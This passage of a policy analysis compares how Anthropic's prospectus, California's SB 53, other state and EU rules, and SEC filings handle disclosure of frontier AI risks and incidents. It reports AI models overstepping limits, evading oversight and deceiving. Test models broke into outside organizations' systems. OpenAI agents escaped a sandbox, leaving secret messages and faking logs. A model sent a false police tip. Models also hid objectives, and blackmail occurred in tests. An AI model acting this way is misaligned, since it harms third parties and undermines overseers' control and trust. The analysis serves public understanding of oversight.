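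Much of the unusual material in the risk factors concerns misaligned behavior, in which a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do much of its research, including safety research. If they misbehaved in that work, they could undermine it or plant weaknesses in future models, according to the passages quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* adds that the company's monitoring does not cover every deployment.

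An earlier, 261-page version of the prospectus also warned that models might realize they are being tested and change their behavior (evaluation awareness), which would make it hard to tell whether they are safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Models might also acquire abilities during training that nobody detects until after release. These admissions matter more to an investor than another warning about misuse because they cast doubt on the tests Anthropic uses to decide whether a model is ready to sell.

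The filing also describes past incidents. Models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. In a set of cybersecurity tests, four models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. A partner company's configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One early model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said that the affected parties had been told and that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also said it had suspended some of its evaluations and riskier training environments.

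Few companies in the matching study told investors anything so specific. Anthropic's prospectus also names harms that almost none of them mention. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", and reports another that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states. The risk factors also cover the spread of dangerous misinformation. So a registrant can write about social harms under the existing rules. By the matching study's lenient standard, though, the sentence on power would probably cover every later incident of that kind at Anthropic.

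Most of these dangers appear in the filing as threats to the business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic raises the possibility that its models are or could become sentient, then discusses the regulation and public pressure that might follow. Anthropic also warns investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophe. That warning is useful to shareholders who want to know whether a disaster would bankrupt the company. It also implies that victims might go unpaid, though their losses are not its subject.

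The filing gives readers little help in judging how likely these risks are. It says that advanced AI "could" pose existential risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, as Nolan notes. "Could" is consistent with that estimate, but also with a chance of one in a million. The filing also doesn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety, which would have let investors compare its warnings with its efforts to prevent the harms.

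SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That is about 15%, compared with 28% for Anthropic, and SpaceX's pages also cover rockets and satellites. The difference doesn't measure candor, since Anthropic's 93 pages include risks such as its dispute with the Pentagon, its unusual voting structure and the possible loss of key staff. And because courts judge materiality against the company as a whole, a danger from an AI model can take up less of the filing when AI is only one of several large businesses.

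### Boilerplate or candor

Long lists of risks are common in filings for initial public offerings, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Lawyers reuse wording from one company to the next, and few investors read all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and read Anthropic's filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he says some parts matter. His larger complaint is that Anthropic plays down the danger. He writes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, because it wants to sound like a normal company.

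The quoted text partly supports this. Anthropic reports that concerns about existential risk exist "both within our organization" and among outside researchers, regulators and others, rather than stating its own view. It is more direct about its business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. But Anthropic also warns in its risk factors, quoted by CBS News, that models built this way could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". This is much more informative than boilerplate, because investors learn that the company considers the same activity both necessary and dangerous.

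Anthropic's warning about blackmail is harder to defend. The filing says future models might resist being shut down and show "behaviour resembling blackmail". According to IBTimes UK, the company is not alleging that Claude does this now, but Tom's Hardware points out that Claude 4 had already attempted blackmail in 2025. Because that happened in a test scenario, Anthropic can fairly say that it has not seen the behavior in ordinary use. Still, someone who read only the warning would think it was speculation, when the company had evidence from its own tests. Presenting a past event as a mere possibility can also create legal liability.

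The main argument on the other side is that companies are liable for what they file. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, an online publication, argued that talk of existential risk had done Anthropic little harm and was even good marketing, because it set the company apart as the careful one. It argued that a prospectus is different because its risk factors are a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy the stock. The account of the cybersecurity tests supports this argument, since it is specific and embarrassing and would make poor advertising.

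A company that leaves out a danger it knows about may be sued if the danger materializes. It runs much less risk by including a danger that turns out to be remote, or by describing a serious one vaguely. The safest course for its lawyers is to list every danger without quantifying any, which makes the filing very long. Investors can therefore take Anthropic's filing as good evidence that its managers regard the dangers it lists as real, but as weak evidence of how large they think those dangers are.

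In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, which even complete candor toward investors would not remedy. He wants a second prospectus to cover those risks.

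## Safety practices that AI developers must publish

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, which is similar to the second prospectus that Chakravorti asked for. The law sets lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue. Its full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

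### What California requires

A developer running 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type for training AI, would reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in about three months if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which refine a model after its main training run, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ on refinement would cross the threshold.

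Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the developer's annual revenue is $500 million or less, the report only has to include the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The report does not have to disclose any safety tests, even if the developer spent a billion dollars on training.

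Developers with more revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They can include this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can say so. The report can be published at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object before release.

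A large developer's safety framework applies to all its frontier models and must describe its approach to ten subjects:

- drawing on national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- reducing the risks that those assessments reveal;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
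- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model responds) from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

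The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so a change could be in effect for a month before the public learns of it.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits what a framework has to cover. It includes only the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A framework can therefore leave out the risk that a criminal gang will use a model for hacking under close supervision. It can also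 leave out disinformation and mass surveillance, so SB 53 doesn't fill the largest gap that Allmendinger and colleagues found in SEC filings.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require them to send that version to the state. Readers cannot check whether a developer has used the trade secrets exemption to hide a bad test result.

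Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, because the duty begins when they release a model to third parties. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as release. Large developers instead cover these models in confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which they submit every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This leaves a significant gap in what the public can see. At Anthropic, for example, models already do much of the research, so a flaw in an unreleased model could affect later models before the public knew about it.

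### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three state laws look intentionally coordinated. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted, but later amendments brought it close to SB 53. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, the main differences are that New York requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

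The states disagreed about whether to require outside checks. An early version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition, CSIS reports. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, does require developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

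Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model passes the lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The company is exempt from these duties if it persuades the AI Office that the model poses no systemic risk. A code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta has refused to.

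Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

Under the code, developers write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as in California, but mainly for the AI Office, which receives the framework unredacted. Developers publish summaries of these documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries. The Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training, which is more useful to copyright holders than to people concerned about catastrophic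 risks.

| Law | In force | Main documents for the public | Main documents for officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report for each released model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Safety framework; transparency report for each released model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |
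| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |

The public therefore sees more in California than in the EU, but regulators see less. A European official can compare a developer's full framework with its report on a particular model. A Californian official making the same comparison would normally start from the redacted versions on the company's website.

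### Stating practices, following them and meeting a standard

A law can require developers to publish their safety practices, to follow the practices they publish, or to meet a standard set by someone else. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their practices and follow them. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework mostly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

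The law sets almost no standard for the practices themselves. A developer must describe how it approaches international standards but need not adopt any. It also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which it must describe, and decides what happens when a model crosses them.

A law that requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for four weeks, and another promises to carry out "appropriate" testing. If both then test a model for one week, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The first developer's lawyers would then be likely to suggest vaguer wording for its next framework.

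A company can change its safety framework considerably, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Framework. The December 2023 version tracked four kinds of danger, including a model's ability to persuade people. In April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI published a revision that removed persuasion from the list and left it to other company policies. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

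SB 53 would have allowed both changes. OpenAI would have had to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days, but the law gives no official the power to reject a justification. Publishing would still have had some value, because outsiders could have compared the old and new versions and criticized what OpenAI had dropped. Revisions can also be improvements, and companies would make fewer commitments if they could never relax one that turned out to be pointless.

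The EU code gives companies less discretion. Signatories must assess four named risks, which Kodama and Chen list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess a risk closely related to the one it had removed from its own list. At a minimum, a developer's security must be designed to stop non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. For most new models, signatories must also use independent evaluators, and the code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days with a model before release.

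Even so, signatories decide for themselves how much systemic risk is acceptable, and must justify that decision to the AI Office. The code sets what a company must examine and, in part, how, but it does much less to set how safe a model has to be.

New York's law requires fuller statements than California's, but neither sets a minimum level of safety. Illinois also requires an auditor, which makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own promises. But an auditor who can only check whether a developer follows its own framework has no grounds for failing a weak framework.

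California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 dropped the requirement. Its final version also removed a provision letting the attorney general write rules, leaving the Department of Technology to advise the legislature on changes to the law. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the most burdensome proposals failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law.

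*What is California's AI safety law*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the best case for this modest approach. According to the paper, much of the law requires major companies to do what they already claimed to do, which levels the playing field. A developer that keeps its promises no longer has to compete with one that publishes nothing. That gain depends on the promises being good and on somebody noticing when a company breaks them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It quotes Newsom's verdict on the bill he signed, that it "does a little, not enough."

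### SB 53 after one year

Scott Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, ten months after it took effect. They broadly support it, calling it a critical first step and saying that more should follow. In their account, the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies claim.

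They write that previously hypothetical dangers were documented that year, when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

They also treat several basic questions about the law as unsettled, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. The level of detail matters most for what the public can learn. If California accepts vague frameworks in the first years, companies will reasonably take them as the standard, and the state will find it harder to ask for more later.

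The Carnegie paper recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and assess companies' claims, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation could make models improve very quickly. If models changed every few weeks, a framework that a company reviews once a year would soon be out of date.

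These recommendations are a partial concession to the point that Americans for Responsible Innovation made. SB 53 does not provide for inspections or require audits, so the state has mostly trusted developers rather than verified their claims. It is too early to say whether the law has made developers safer, because the first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027 and the frameworks published so far mostly show what companies say they do.

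After finishing their work on the study, one author joined Anthropic and another joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The moves show how few people know this subject well, and how often the same people advise on the rules, apply them and work for the companies that must follow them.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three main sets of federal rules for frontier AI, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ more in what developers would have to prove than in what they would have to publish.

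The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with four co-sponsors. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty in that version:

| Developer | Size test, in addition to a model above 10²⁶ operations | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
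| Frontier | None | Public transparency reports; incident reports to the regulator |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | All of the above, plus a public safety framework, a public audit report with redactions, an entry in a public register, and reports to the regulator on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | All of the above, plus continuous access for an independent verifier |

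This would close some of the gaps in SB 53. Every frontier developer would have to cover risk assessments in its transparency report, so the start-up with a billion-dollar training budget could no longer leave them out. The start-up would also have to publish a framework if it earned just over $50 million across the three years. A developer with no revenue would still not have to publish one, however much it spent.

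The July version also required the regulator to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, a power that no California official has. For the largest developers, verifiers would assess whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This external standard is very loose, because a company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

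The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, a clause its sponsors aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

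Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organizations would do the verification. Licensing puts the burden on the developer, because a regulator could refuse permission to release a model if the developer provided too little evidence. But that evidence need not be made public, so a licensing law can be much stricter than SB 53 and still give the public less information.

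The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) states that the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and would let states add stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which none of the state laws requires.

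The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, order a company to specify and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. The company would still write the commitment itself, as in California, but could no longer omit it. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

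None of the three is likely to pass this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By late November, however, Trahan's office had not released the full text of the revision. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, though some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

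## Safety incidents that must be reported

A rule on incident reporting must specify which events trigger a report, who decides whether such an event has happened, how soon the report is due and who may read it. The rules compared here all let the company decide whether an event has happened, at least at first, but they differ widely on the other three points.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reads the report |
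|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same four kinds | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A financially material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company finds it material | Anyone |

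### What the state laws count

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
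- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The first three kinds of incident all require harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until someone got hurt. Officials would already know from the news about an event that killed more than 50 people, so a report would add little. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's purpose is to track "severe or high-risk events", but only the fourth kind covers a high-risk event that has not yet hurt anyone.

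For that fourth kind, the developer must decide whether a model's behavior amounted to deception and whether it showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely, both of which are difficult to judge. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot answer such questions before the investigation that the report is meant to start. An unsure developer can decide in good faith that it has nothing to report, and officials will not know there was anything to dispute.

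The report can be very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the reporting section on Counsel Stack. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. In an emergency, the developer sends the 24-hour notice to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

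The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can take months to notice a problem and still report on time. New York's 72-hour deadline will bring reports in sooner, but after three days a developer may know little about the cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice at first and a full account once the developer has dealt with the incident.

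### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's code of practice already requires companies to report incidents in stages. According to Kodama and Chen's guide, a company that has signed the code has two days to make its first report if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious breach of cybersecurity, ten if somebody dies, and fifteen if it does serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures, whereas a report to California may be a single paragraph.

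The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms, but the Act has no equivalent of California's category for models that deceive their developers.

The Act's definition of a serious incident also fits general-purpose models badly. EU lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, and added the rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. A model that broke into a company's systems and copied its data might therefore not cause a serious incident under the Act.

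The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that, like the code of practice, treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Neither document binds companies or courts, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and will follow its own reading. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's separate draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems does not address general-purpose models. The Commission has also published a form for reports about the most powerful models and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

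### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

US securities law does not generally require companies to report safety incidents, but since December 2023 it has required them to report material cyberattacks. The SEC's rule covers unauthorized events on or through a registrant's information systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. If the registrant finds such an incident material, it must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and effect on the company under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. It may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

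The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but the rule doesn't specify a number of days. A company that discovers a breach on the first of the month and reasonably needs three weeks to find out what the hackers took could therefore file near the end of the month and still comply.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 days, and then by 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T told investors in July. A frontier developer whose model had found a way into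 many companies' networks could make a good case for a similar delay.

Item 106 of Regulation S-K also requires registrants to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk, what role the board and management play, and whether cyber risks have materially affected the company. This part of the rule resembles a safety framework, but it does not require any particular safeguard.

Some companies soon used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that hackers linked to the Russian state had read senior executives' emails. It said that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing a few days later. Companies had good reason to be cautious, since an unnecessary filing carries less legal risk than a late one. But investors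 could no longer assume that an incident reported under Item 1.05 was material.

In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found material. He suggested reporting all other incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for other events, and many companies switched to it. The first report of a material incident can still be vague, because a company that does not yet know the damage can say so and amend the filing later.

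Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project credit the rule with better disclosures and say companies adapted to it easily because earlier SEC guidance had prepared them. They offer no measurements of their own, and the precautionary filings suggest a more mixed result. In May 2025, banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05, partly because publicity during an attack can help the attackers. They could point to a case from November 2023, when a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

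### A matching item for AI

The AI Disclosures Project wants Form 8-K to include an AI item, modeled on Item 1.05, that would require companies to report incidents with a meaningful effect on the business. Its examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that a company must put right for its customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

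The project argues that companies do not know where in their filings to report AI's effects. In its collection of filings about AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, most disclosures of those effects appeared under Item 8.01, which is voluntary. Confusion may be the reason, but most of the filings were good news, and a company that wants to publicize good news would naturally use a voluntary heading.

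A dedicated item would make it harder for a company to treat an AI failure as something no rule covers, and investors would know where to look. But the largest companies might seldom use it. Amazon made 14 filings about AI in those three years and Alphabet about nine, and few AI failures would be material for companies of that size. Companies would also be unsure what counts as material, which is what led to the precautionary cyber filings. And they would seldom have to report near misses, since a business might lose only a few days of testing when a model almost escaped.

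### Test models that attacked other organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, and the models apparently went looking for the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. About 1,200 AI agents (copies of the models working on tasks) were involved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

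Nobody was injured, so only SB 53's fourth kind of incident could apply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

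When Arnold and Llerena examined the case in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow's testimony, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much harder to argue that they had not deceived their developer.

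The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part of the test to meet. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these models did both. But the damage was far below what the law counts as a catastrophe. LawAI adds that outsiders do not know whether the main model involved had passed the law's computing threshold. The case for requiring a report is stronger than it looked at the hearing, but OpenAI could still reasonably have decided that it did not have to make one.

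OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. LawAI doubts that the Act's wording alone required this, since there was no physical damage, but thinks that the Commission's guidelines and the code probably cover it. The duty to report may also have depended on which models were involved. The main one was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers such models. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, happened to go on public sale on July 9, during the incident. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack.

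Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic's prospectus later described. SB 53 fits this case less well, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade its oversight. Under EU law, whether the breaches had to be reported would again depend on how serious they were and whether any of the models was on the European market.

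Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to file a Form 8-K, because neither was a registrant in July. If both had been, their obligations under Item 1.05 might have differed. OpenAI's agents moved through its own internal network without permission, which fits the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether the incident was material. Anthropic's models reached other organizations' systems. Item 1.05 concerns danger to the registrant's own systems and information, so a company whose model attacks someone else may have nothing to report under it.

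If OpenAI had been a listed company, the AI item that Strauss and colleagues propose would probably have required it to file once California's attorney general began investigating, because the investigation affects compliance. OpenAI might not have had to file on the day it learned of the attack.

### The false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to press reports in October, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

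None of the rules clearly required a report. The tip injured nobody, and it does not fit SB 53's fourth kind of incident because the model misled the police, not its developer. SB 53 also does not list false police reports among the crimes that could lead to a catastrophe. In the EU, the tip was not a cybersecurity breach, and Anthropic would have had to report it only if it had seriously harmed someone or infringed fundamental rights, for example by leading the police to arrest an innocent person. Anthropic was still private, and one spam message would hardly have been material to investors even if it had been public.

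A regulator could still have learned from the case that the developer's monitoring had failed. The model contacted a public authority, and the developer did not notice for about two months. The next unnoticed message might do more damage. SB 53's 15-day reporting period would not have shortened the two-month delay, even if the tip had qualified for reporting, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

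### Proposals to widen the definition

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

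OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests, but not the police tip. It would also leave out many escapes in which no outsider's data was at risk. KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed one such escape in July, in which a model got out of its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A duty to monitor also doesn't by itself require a company to report what it finds.

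LawAI proposes a much wider definition. Even if no one is harmed, a developer would have to report when a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, or when someone steals unreleased weights. It would also have to report near misses and anything else it considers important for public safety. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including smaller ones. The developer would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which is the requirement most relevant to the police tip.

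The main advantage of LawAI's approach is that a company can usually tell whether a model broke out of a test environment, whereas it can argue for months about whether catastrophic risk has increased. The disadvantage is that companies would file more reports. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If other developers have similar numbers, the Office of Emergency Services could receive hundreds of reports a year and would need technical staff to find the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena answer that a wide definition is acceptable if most reports are brief, and they would keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

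State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI case. That bill counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, as an incident even if no one was injured. But it required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument under that bill.

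Governor Newsom has since moved toward a wider definition. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, he told state agencies to recommend changes to the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the recommendations were due by November 16 and were to include reporting "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On November 18, his office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its definition.

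### Confidential or public reports

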